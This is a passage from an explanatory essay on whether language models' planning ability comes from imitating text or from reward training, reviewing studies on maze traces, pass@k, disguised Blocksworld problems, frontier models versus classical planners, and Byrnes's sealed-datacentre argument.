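The experiment also doesn't show that written search is always irrelevant to the answer. When the second model solved a maze of the training type, its trace was a valid A-star search 97.7 percent of the time. Those mazes have no loops, so only one route connects the start and the goal, and a network can find it without comparing alternatives. A harder task might require the network to use its text. Valmeekam and colleagues say only that intermediate text doesn't need to have a meaning people can read, and they accept that it sometimes may.

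They also found that copying correct traces doesn't fully teach the algorithm. A model trained on traces of 1,000 to 3,500 tokens solved 67.8 percent of new mazes with traces in that range. It solved only 16.2 percent of mazes whose traces would have been 4,000 to 4,500 tokens long, though A-star would have solved them all. About half of its correct answers to these longer mazes followed an invalid search.

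Reward training raised one model's accuracy on mazes with loops from 56.2 to 89.1 percent, but the share of its correct answers with a valid trace fell from 81.1 to 43.4 percent. The rewards depended only on the route, so nothing in the training kept the traces valid.

### Checking and backtracking in human text

The traces in these experiments came from computer programs. People seldom record a search so completely, although a forum post might describe a failed attempt at a proof, or a worked solution might include a check of the result. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) used a language model to measure how often four habits appeared in 200,000 documents from collections of mathematical web pages: checking results, backtracking, setting subgoals and working backwards from the goal. Even in these collections, checking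 and backtracking were infrequent.

The researchers then gave identical reward training on Countdown to two small models, Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-3B and Meta's Llama-3.2-3B, which have about 3 billion weights each. Both started with similarly low scores, but Qwen already showed all four habits more often than Llama. About 30 steps into training, Qwen's answers became much longer and more accurate. Qwen ended with a score of about 60 percent and Llama with about 30 percent.

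To test whether the habits caused the difference, the researchers trained Llama on extra text before training it with rewards. Some of this text was a set of 1,000 attempts at Countdown puzzles, written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet to display particular habits. The rest came from mathematical web pages, sorted by whether they contained the habits.

| Extra text before reward training | Llama's result after reward training |
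|---|---|
| None | About 30% |
| Placeholder tokens, as long as the attempts | About the same as with no extra text |
| Attempts that show the habits | As good as Qwen or better |
| Attempts that show the habits but end in wrong answers | The same as with correct answers |
| Mathematical text with the habits | About as good as Qwen |
| Mathematical text with few of the habits | Limited improvement |

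The placeholder tokens gave Llama room for just as much extra computation but didn't help, the opposite of the result with the shuffled maze traces. One likely reason is that a Countdown player has to try combinations and react to the results, which placeholder tokens don't allow. The success of the wrong attempts is easier to explain, because they still showed how to try something, notice that it had failed and try again. The model could then learn from the rewards which attempts were right.

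Reward training also changed the habits. When Llama had learned all four, the rewards strengthened checking and backtracking and weakened the other two. Late in its training, Qwen stopped writing comments such as "which is too high" and just listed combinations until it found one that worked.

The mathematical text was only 8.3 million tokens, less than a hundred-thousandth of a trillion-token pretraining set. So a model can pick up the habit of searching even if human writing contains few records of it. But Qwen-2.5-32B, a larger language model, had rewritten the web pages as questions, thoughts and answers, which probably made the habits easier to learn than from the original pages. The experiment also covers only one game, and it doesn't explain how Qwen acquired its habits.

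### How often a model succeeds and what it can solve

Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues' results suggest that reward training strengthens what a model already does. Researchers disagree about whether it can also add abilities that the model lacked. Much of the disagreement concerns a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is right. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then

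$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

A model with a 1 percent chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a pass@1 of 1 percent but a pass@256 of 92 percent, because only one of the 256 attempts has to succeed. Suppose one model has a 1 percent chance on every problem in a test, while another always solves half the problems and never solves the rest. The second model scores far higher with one attempt per problem, 50 percent to 1 percent, but the first scores higher with 256 attempts, 92 percent to 50 percent.

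*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found this pattern in real models. One experiment trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B by reward on 2,000 competition mathematics problems and tested it on 821 others.

| Steps of reward training | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
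| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The trained model was nearly three times as likely to be right on its first attempt, but with 256 attempts it solved fewer problems than the base model. The researchers found the same reversal with larger models of up to 32 billion weights, and with programming and visual problems. In a 2024 mathematics competition with 30 problems, a base model could solve 23 and its reward-trained version could solve 19, all of which the base model could also solve.

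A base model with hundreds of attempts can sometimes guess the right number, so the researchers read the reasoning behind rare correct answers. In one set of school mathematics problems, the base model had solved 25 of the hardest, and for 24 of them at least one of its solutions used sound reasoning. Guessing is also very unlikely to explain the programming results, because a program has to pass a series of tests.

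Yue and colleagues conclude that reward training mostly makes models reliable at things they could already do occasionally. Like Byrnes, they think pretraining makes rewards reachable, but they also see it as a limit, because a pretrained model's attempts stay close to what it learned from text and rarely include anything very different for rewards to reinforce.

The way training programs calculate rewards makes this limit concrete. A widely used method, GRPO, has the model make several attempts at the same problem and compares each attempt's reward with the average. Attempt i gets the score

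$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

where r is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and std is the standard deviation. If one of eight attempts is right, it scores about 2.6 and each of the others about −0.4, so training makes the successful attempt more likely. If all eight are wrong, there is no difference between them and nothing to learn. A model with a one in 1,000 chance of solving a problem gets at least one success in eight attempts only about 0.8 percent of the time.

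Imitation doesn't have this limit. Yue and colleagues also tested a model trained to copy the long written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model. It solved clearly more problems than its base model, however many attempts each had.

### Evidence that reward training can add abilities

The main challenge to this conclusion is that the reward training may have been too short or too narrow. Work on prolonged reinforcement learning (ProRL) claims that models do learn to solve new problems when they are trained for more steps on a broader range of tasks. The method also periodically resets the reference model, an earlier version that the training keeps the new one close to. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), practitioners describe a negative result from their own reward training. With 64 attempts per problem, their base model solved 20 of 30 problems and their reward-trained model solved 19. They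 cancelled a longer run because of this, but they hadn't tried the ProRL recipe. They cite ProRL as a reason for caution about their result and regard the wider question as open.

*RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) trained a model on a family of programming problems that it practically never solved. The researchers first rewarded the model for each test its program passed, even if the program as a whole was wrong. This moved the model away from complete failure, but it still solved fewer than 1 percent of the problems. They then rewarded only fully correct programs. The model barely improved for about 450 steps, then suddenly discovered the key strategy, and its pass@k rose to almost 100 percentage points above the original model's.

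The partial rewards played the same role as learning did in Hinton and Nowlan's simulated organisms. The result is strong evidence against a general rule that rewards can't take a model beyond its starting abilities, although it concerns a specially chosen family of problems.

A model can also gain new abilities while its pass@256 falls. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) followed individual problems through training and found that the model learned to solve some but lost the ability to solve others, and these losses increasingly cancelled the gains. Training only on problems where none of eight attempts had succeeded raised pass@256 above the base model's on difficult tests, whereas training on easier problems could lower it. The losses therefore seem to come from practising problems the model already solves, which makes its answers less varied.

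If so, better training methods should reduce the losses. *Flat-RLVR* (2026) reports that a modified GRPO lost 2.8 percent of problems that the base model could solve and gained 6.3 percent that it couldn't. Ordinary GRPO still fell behind the base model as the number of attempts increased.

### What a base model needs first

Differences in the models' starting points explain much of the conflict. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) concludes from controlled experiments that reward training raises pass@128 only when pretraining has left room for improvement on the task and the training problems are just beyond what the model can reliably do. Yue and colleagues found no gain on standard mathematics and programming tests, which fail the first condition because pretraining covers them heavily.

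*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) is the most explicit attempt to settle whether reward training creates new abilities. Qu argues that the question has no general answer, because it depends on whether the base model ever writes a complete solution within a realistic number of attempts, and on whether it can carry out the individual steps when told which one to do.

Qu tested this with two operations on five-digit strings. The first moves the leading digit to the end, and the second adds 3 to the leading digit, dropping any tens. Applied in that order, they turn 48213 into 82134 and then into 12134. Each test problem required two to four operations, including both kinds. The table shows the results for Qwen3-1.7B, one of the three small models tested.

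| Examples before reward training | Pass@1 before and after | Pass@64 before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Each operation separately | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| The same, plus 100 combined problems | 6.4% → 45.2% | 18.0% → 48.2% |
| The same, plus 300 combined problems | 75.1% → 98.8% | 89.3% → 100% |

In the first row, the model could perform each operation perfectly but never combined them, so reward training had no successes to reinforce. After 100 examples of combined problems, it occasionally succeeded, and reward training then made its answers more reliable and enabled it to solve more problems. After 300 examples, the remaining room for improvement was mostly in reliability.

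Gemma-3-1B, a small Google model, seemed to be an exception. It had learned only the separate operations and solved none of the 150 test problems in 64 attempts each, yet reward training raised its pass@1 to 47.6 percent. Qu found in the training logs that the model had been able to solve 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts. Those few successes were apparently enough for reward training to strengthen a very rare ability that the test had not detected.

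These are tiny models on an artificial task, and Qu acknowledges that no one has yet shown that the second property predicts anything the first doesn't. The central result is still persuasive because it fits the other experiments. The programming model in *RL Grokking Recipe* needed partial rewards before it could find complete solutions, and Llama needed examples of backtracking before it could learn from rewards to play Countdown well.

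Studies of how training changes a model internally also suggest that much reward training relies on existing skills. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) compares base models with versions trained to write out their reasoning. It concludes that reward training mainly teaches a model when to use mechanisms it already has, whereas copying another model's reasoning changes the mechanisms themselves. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) reports that reward training changed the probabilities of a model's outputs but not its internal representations of arithmetic errors.

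Some basic skills seem hard to add after pretraining. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) studied whether models could combine two facts without writing anything down, such as working out which country a person's birthplace is in. Models with 8 billion weights began to show even the simplest form of this skill only after a trillion tokens of pretraining. Further training could supply such missing skills only if it lasted about as long as pretraining.

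*Continually self-improving AI* (2026) goes further and argues that no amount of later training can bring out an ability that pretraining didn't supply. Its evidence is that a model trained on only 1,000 further examples reasoned as well as o1-preview, an early OpenAI model that wrote out its reasoning. This shows how much ability one model already had, but not that rewards can never build a new ability. The programming experiment is a direct counterexample, unless "ability" includes every ingredient from which a solution could be made. The Sokoban networks are another counterexample, because they learned to plan from rewards without any pretraining.

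Researchers had not settled the dispute as of late 2026, and *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) calls it contested. The paper's experiments show that the results depend heavily on the order of training. According to Qu's summary, reward training applied directly to a partly pretrained model can improve both pass@1 and results with many attempts. If the model first learns to imitate worked solutions, reward training mainly makes it more reliable. The evidence best supports Qu's position that reward training usually makes rare successes common, but can go beyond what a base model visibly does when partial rewards, suitable problems or a few lucky attempts give it something to reinforce.

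### Why reliability matters for long plans

The distinction between reliability and new ability matters less as plans get longer, because a model that can do every step may still almost never complete the whole plan. Suppose a plan has 100 steps, each with an 80 percent chance of being right, and one mistake ruins the plan. The chance of success is 0.8¹⁰⁰, or about 2 in 10 billion. If reward training on shorter tasks raises the chance for each step to 99 percent, the plan succeeds 37 percent of the time.

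Backtracking has a similar effect. If the model notices 90 percent of its mistakes and always corrects the ones it notices, its chance of getting each step right rises from 80 to 98 percent, and the 100-step plan succeeds about 13 percent of the time. Backtracking is rare in human text, but it can make a large difference once rewards have made it routine.

### Outcome selection from a better starting point

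Developers of current language models still use some outcome selection, through reward training, but they apply it when the model can already write sensible attempts and sometimes checks or revises them. This is compatible with Byrnes's estimate that nearly all of a model's skill comes from imitation, because the small remainder can still determine whether the model searches reliably.

This changes the fifth step of the argument, that models get planning without the search evolution needed. Imitation spares them most of the search for a starting point, and in Countdown it supplied the habit of backtracking. Training with rewards then determined which habits the models kept and how they used them. A current chatbot's written search usually comes from both imitation and rewards, so it isn't evidence that copying human text was enough.

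Once reward training has produced a model that searches well in writing, other models can learn from its text. The model that copied DeepSeek-R1 gained, by imitation alone, abilities that reward training had not given a similar model. But DeepSeek-R1 had itself been trained by reward, so the selection had already taken place.

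## Planning problems that differ from the training text

Researchers can test for planning without looking inside a model by changing a problem's wording but keeping its structure. Suppose a model gets a timetable in which Leeds, London and Brighton have been renamed Zorv, Plim and Quast. A traveller who compares arrival times will find the best route just as easily. A model that relies on the rule "from the north of England to the south coast, change in London" can no longer use it. If a model's good plans come from patterns copied from text, it should stop producing them when the familiar words are gone, but if they come from a general procedure, it should still plan well.

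*On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2023) traces the method to 1998, when Drew McDermott put disguised problems into the International Planning Competition. The entrants were classical planners, programs that search for a sequence of actions using a formal list of rules. McDermott wanted to check that they didn't depend on knowing the type of problem in advance.

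### One block problem in two vocabularies

The standard example is Blocksworld, in which a hand moves blocks one at a time and can lift a block only if nothing is on top of it. *PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022), a collection of planning tests for language models, includes a problem with four blocks. The blue block starts on the orange one, the red and yellow blocks start on the table, and the goal is to put the orange block on the blue one.

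The disguised version, Mystery Blocksworld, gives every action and fact a misleading name. For example, "block b is on block c" becomes "b craves c", and an empty hand becomes "harmony".

| Step | Ordinary wording | Disguised wording |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unstack the blue block from the orange block | Feast b from c |
| 2 | Put down the blue block | Succumb b |
| 3 | Pick up the orange block | Attack c |
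| 4 | Stack the orange block on the blue block | Overcome c from b |

Someone who has never heard of the blocks can still solve the disguised problem by working backwards through the rules. The goal is "c craves b", which only Overcome can produce. Overcome requires "province b" and "pain c". Attack produces "pain c", but it requires harmony, "planet c" and "province c", and "province c" is false at the start. Feast makes "province c" true but removes harmony and "province b", which Succumb then restores.

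Another version uses random strings, so unstacking becomes "wio5amhq7814n006". Even a crude computer search finds a plan almost at once in all three versions, because four blocks can be arranged in only 73 ways and five blocks in 501.

### The first results

In the 2023 study, GPT-4 solved 210 of 600 problems that had three to five blocks and used ordinary wording. It solved only one when the names were misleading and none when they were random strings. Valmeekam and colleagues concluded that its successes probably came from pattern matching, since changing the names shouldn't affect reasoning. They also gave 50 people one ordinary problem each, and 39 found a valid plan. They didn't test those people on renamed problems, so the study doesn't show how much renaming would lower human performance.

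Feedback helped GPT-4 much more when the problems used familiar words. The researchers took 50 ordinary problems and 50 disguised ones that GPT-4 had failed, and had a checking program point out the errors in its plans for up to 15 rounds. GPT-4 then solved 41 of the ordinary problems and 5 of the disguised ones.

In a small test of imitation from the same study, researchers trained the older GPT-3 on examples from a set of 1,000 block problems with their finished plans. The model then solved 122 of the 600 test problems, up from six when it was given only a single example in the prompt. It still failed on about four fifths of the problems, even though they were very small.

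Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024), in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, repeated the tests with newer models. They also gave GPT-4 a dictionary of the disguised terms, explaining for example that "craves" means "is on top of", but it still solved only 10 percent of the disguised problems. GPT-4 could translate between the two vocabularies and solve a third of the ordinary problems, but it rarely managed to translate a disguised problem and then solve it.

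The first large improvement came with o1-preview, which OpenAI had trained by reward.

| Model | Ordinary wording | Misleading names | Random strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 35% | 0.2% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 63% | 0.8% | – |
| o1-preview | 98% | 53% | 37% |

o1-preview still solved only 24 percent of 110 ordinary problems that had up to 20 blocks and needed at least 20 steps. When the researchers made 100 small problems impossible, it recognised only 27 of them as impossible and wrote a full plan for 54. A classical planner solved all the original problems in about a quarter of a second each.

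The improvement from GPT-4 to o1-preview fits the idea that reward training makes checking and backtracking routine. But this isn't a controlled comparison, because OpenAI has not published the details of either model's training.

### Frontier models against classical planners

More recent models handle far larger problems. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) created 45 new problems in each of eight domains, including Blocksworld, Sokoban and parcel delivery. The Blocksworld problems had up to 477 blocks. Each model had one attempt per problem and no outside tools, and a program checked every plan. The classical planners used for comparison had 30 minutes per problem. The researchers have since added newer models.

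| System | Solved with ordinary names (of 360) | Solved with random strings (of 360) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu, the best classical planner | 234 | 234 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro beat the best planner on ordinary problems and nearly matched it when the names in the problems were replaced with random ones. Random names reduced the number of problems it solved by 6 percent, compared with 26 percent for GPT-5 and 100 percent for GPT-4.1. Gemini also wrote much more reasoning when the names were random, so it still needed less reasoning when the words were familiar.

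A model might solve disguised problems by recognising the originals. Corrêa and colleagues read Gemini 3.1 Pro's written reasoning and found that it regularly identified four of the eight domains, including Blocksworld and Sokoban, despite the random names, but never identified the other four. Disguise reduced the number of problems it solved by seven in each group, from 104 to 97 in the domains it identified and from 141 to 134 in the others. If recognition explained its success, the loss should have been much larger in the domains it didn't identify.

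These results rule out simple recall of familiar wording, but a model can pass the test without comparing alternatives. Gemini often solved block problems by moving every block to the table and then building the goal from the bottom up. This method always works and takes at most four actions per block, or 1,908 for 477 blocks. The model never has to choose between two promising plans, but it does have to track where every block is, which is a considerable achievement over hundreds of steps.

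Other domains require actions to be ordered carefully. In Floortile, robots paint a floor and can't cross tiles they have painted, so a wrong move can make the problem unsolvable. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 25 of these problems and Scorpion Maidu solved 21, though a good rule about which tiles to paint first might be enough to solve them too. In Sokoban, where simple rules help less, Scorpion Maidu solved 22 problems and Gemini solved 15.

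In *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026) disguised block problems differently, by rewriting them as operations on an abstract diagram, such as detaching a point from its parent. The table becomes a central point and each tower an arm, as in the path-star task, and the model has to find which arm contains the block it needs.

Gemini 3 Pro found plans for collecting more than 100 blocks from different towers and stacking them. In the diagram version, it began to fail at about 90 blocks and failed consistently beyond 150. The researchers suggest that the wording of the ordinary problems helped the model, and that the diagram version was also a less familiar kind of task.

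Successful plans took about 47 tokens of reasoning per step, whatever their length, so a 300-step plan took about 14,000 tokens. A search that explored many combinations would usually need more tokens per step as plans got longer. The constant rate suggests that the model broke each problem into separate parts: find the tower with the next block, clear whatever is above it, and put the block in place.

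The model did worse when the parts of a problem interacted. When each tower contained two of the required blocks, it found a valid plan for about 58 percent of problems, but a plan of the shortest possible length for only 10 percent. The paper's summary describes Gemini's plans as almost perfectly optimal. That seems inconsistent with the paper's results even on the simpler problems, with one required block per tower, where Gemini found a shortest possible plan for 21 percent.

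Both studies draw partly on what models write while reasoning, and Bohnet and colleagues saw only summaries of it. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) reports that Kambhampati's group has warned researchers against treating such text as a record of thinking. The experiment with traces from the wrong maze supports the warning, which applies to the accounts of how Gemini solved problems but not to the counts of problems solved.

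Older models still depend heavily on wording. *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi, 2026) gave Qwen 2.5-72B the same 40 small block problems five times, replacing more of the names with meaningless tokens each time.

| Names replaced | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| 0% | 67.5% |
| 25% | 62.5% |
| 50% | 47.5% |
| 75% | 37.5% |
| 100% | 40.0% |

The rules and the shortest plans stayed the same, so the fall from 27 solved problems to 16 must come from the names. The sample is too small to say much about the steps in between. Qwen's ability depended partly on familiar words, but it still solved more than half as many problems without any of them, so it was not relying on word association alone.

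### Correct answers that make unlikely text

McCoy, Yao and colleagues, in *Embers of autoregression* (2024), looked for traces of pretraining in a different way, by keeping the task the same and varying how probable the correct answer was as text. In one task, a model had to decode messages in which every letter had moved 13 places through the alphabet, so that "Stay here!" became "Fgnl urer!". The procedure is the same for every message, but GPT-4 decoded 51 percent of messages correctly when the answer was an ordinary sentence and 13 percent when it was an improbable string of words.

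McCoy and colleagues had predicted this from the way models learn. A system that has learned which text is probable should weigh an answer by how well it fits the coded message and by how likely it is in general:

$$P(\text{answer} \mid \text{message}) \propto P(\text{message} \mid \text{answer}) \times P(\text{answer})$$

The second factor matters because models read the code imperfectly. If they read it perfectly, the first factor would be zero for every wrong answer. In one message, some names "were chanted for security reasons", but GPT-4 wrote "changed", which differs by one letter. Suppose its reading of the code favoured "chanted" by 9 to 1, but "changed" was 50 times as likely in such a sentence. The odds would then be 50 to 9 in favour of the wrong word, which is a probability of about 85 percent.

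GPT-4 also did better on common tasks than on rare ones of equal difficulty. It decoded at least half of the messages when each letter had been shifted 1, 3 or 13 places in the alphabet, the shifts people use most online. It decoded fewer than 3 percent for every other shift. A person who understood the method could apply it to any shift.

These tasks involve no planning, but the same bias could distort plans. If the line from St Pancras is closed, the best route from Leeds to Brighton may be one that few people have written down, and a model would be biased towards the usual one.

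The effect became weaker in o1 but didn't go away. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) found that o1-preview decoded 92 percent of the messages with the most probable answers and 47 percent of those with the least probable. It also used more reasoning tokens when the answer was improbable. It did almost as well on rare tasks as on common ones. For example, it was nearly perfect at forming acronyms from either the first or the second letters of words. But it again did worse on rare tasks when the researchers made the tasks harder, such as by asking it to sort words that all began with "i" into reverse alphabetical order.

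McCoy and colleagues suggest that a model may favour probable text both when writing its reasoning and when judging which reasoning looks right. If so, reward training would improve a model's methods without removing the preferences it learned by imitation. *Strategy-Induct* (2026) reports that explicit written instructions helped models most with the rarer shifts, which suggests that the gap between common and rare tasks persisted in models after GPT-4. Neither paper measures how much the probability of the answer affects the strongest current models.

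### Byrnes's sealed datacentre

Text contains many solutions to the old problems behind the disguises, so a stricter test would ask for something that no human had written. In the discussion below his 2026 essay, Byrnes proposes an extreme version, which is to seal millions of language models in a datacentre with a virtual world and open it after the equivalent of thousands of years. Byrnes thinks that language models as we know them would not have produced anything like the science and industry that humans did.

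According to Byrnes, models could write textbooks about their discoveries and read them back, but he thinks models cope badly with a large body of connected new ideas that their weights don't already contain. They could instead train on their discoveries, but they would need a way to choose which ideas to keep. If they kept whatever seemed right, errors would build up. He argues that the choice would have to depend on what worked, which would bring back outcome selection.

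Byrnes also doubts that imitation teaches the process of discovery. Suppose a model trains on the diaries of 1,000 people who each spent a month learning category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics. He expects it to learn category theory, along with the mistakes beginners make, but not how to make sense of a field that nobody has invented yet. He thinks the model would learn what people knew at each stage better than it would learn how they got from one stage to the next.

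One reader replied that if humans could build a civilisation in the box, a perfect imitator of humans could too, so failure would show that current models imitate badly without showing anything about the limits of imitation. Byrnes answered that he was making the narrower claim that models have no equivalent of the learning people continue to do over months and years. Sutton's objection that models don't learn from surprises concerns the same gap.

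The reader also suggested that good notes might make up for a short memory. In response, Byrnes imagined a series of capable people living a century before linear algebra, each of whom works for an hour and leaves notes for the next. He thinks they would never invent linear algebra, because learning the existing ideas well enough to add to them takes far longer than an hour.

Another reader had watched a coding agent carry out an analysis, fix its own errors and reach conclusions that nobody had known. Developers could add such findings to the next model's training text. Byrnes didn't count this as going beyond the training data, because a person could read and immediately understand the findings, whereas a new field like linear algebra takes weeks to absorb.

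Nobody can run Byrnes's datacentre experiment, and to succeed in it, models would need more than planning. They would also need lasting memory, a way to correct mistakes and the ability to build on their own work for centuries. A person who could no longer form lasting memories would fail too, but could still plan well enough to compare two trains to Brighton. Even if Byrnes is right about the datacentre, models may plan well within the fields they already know.

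### What an original proof would show

Open problems in mathematics make a smaller version of the test practical. Suppose a language model proves a conjecture that mathematicians have worked on for years. Unless an older paper contained a solution that nobody had noticed, the model can't have recalled the proof. It is also unlikely to have found the proof through a lucky string of plausible steps, because every step has to be valid and many make sense only in light of a distant goal.

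Such a proof would be much stronger evidence of planning ability than solving a disguised block problem, for which a simple rule may be enough. It wouldn't refute Byrnes, though, because mathematicians would already have asked the question and built the field it belongs to.

Seeing a model solve a planning problem unlike its training text would teach us little about where the ability came from. Developers normally train current models using rewards, and those models can write down and abandon many approaches before they answer. Outside tools, such as programs that check proofs, may help as well. To find out how much imitation alone can do, researchers would have to give the same problem and tools to a model that had only been pretrained.
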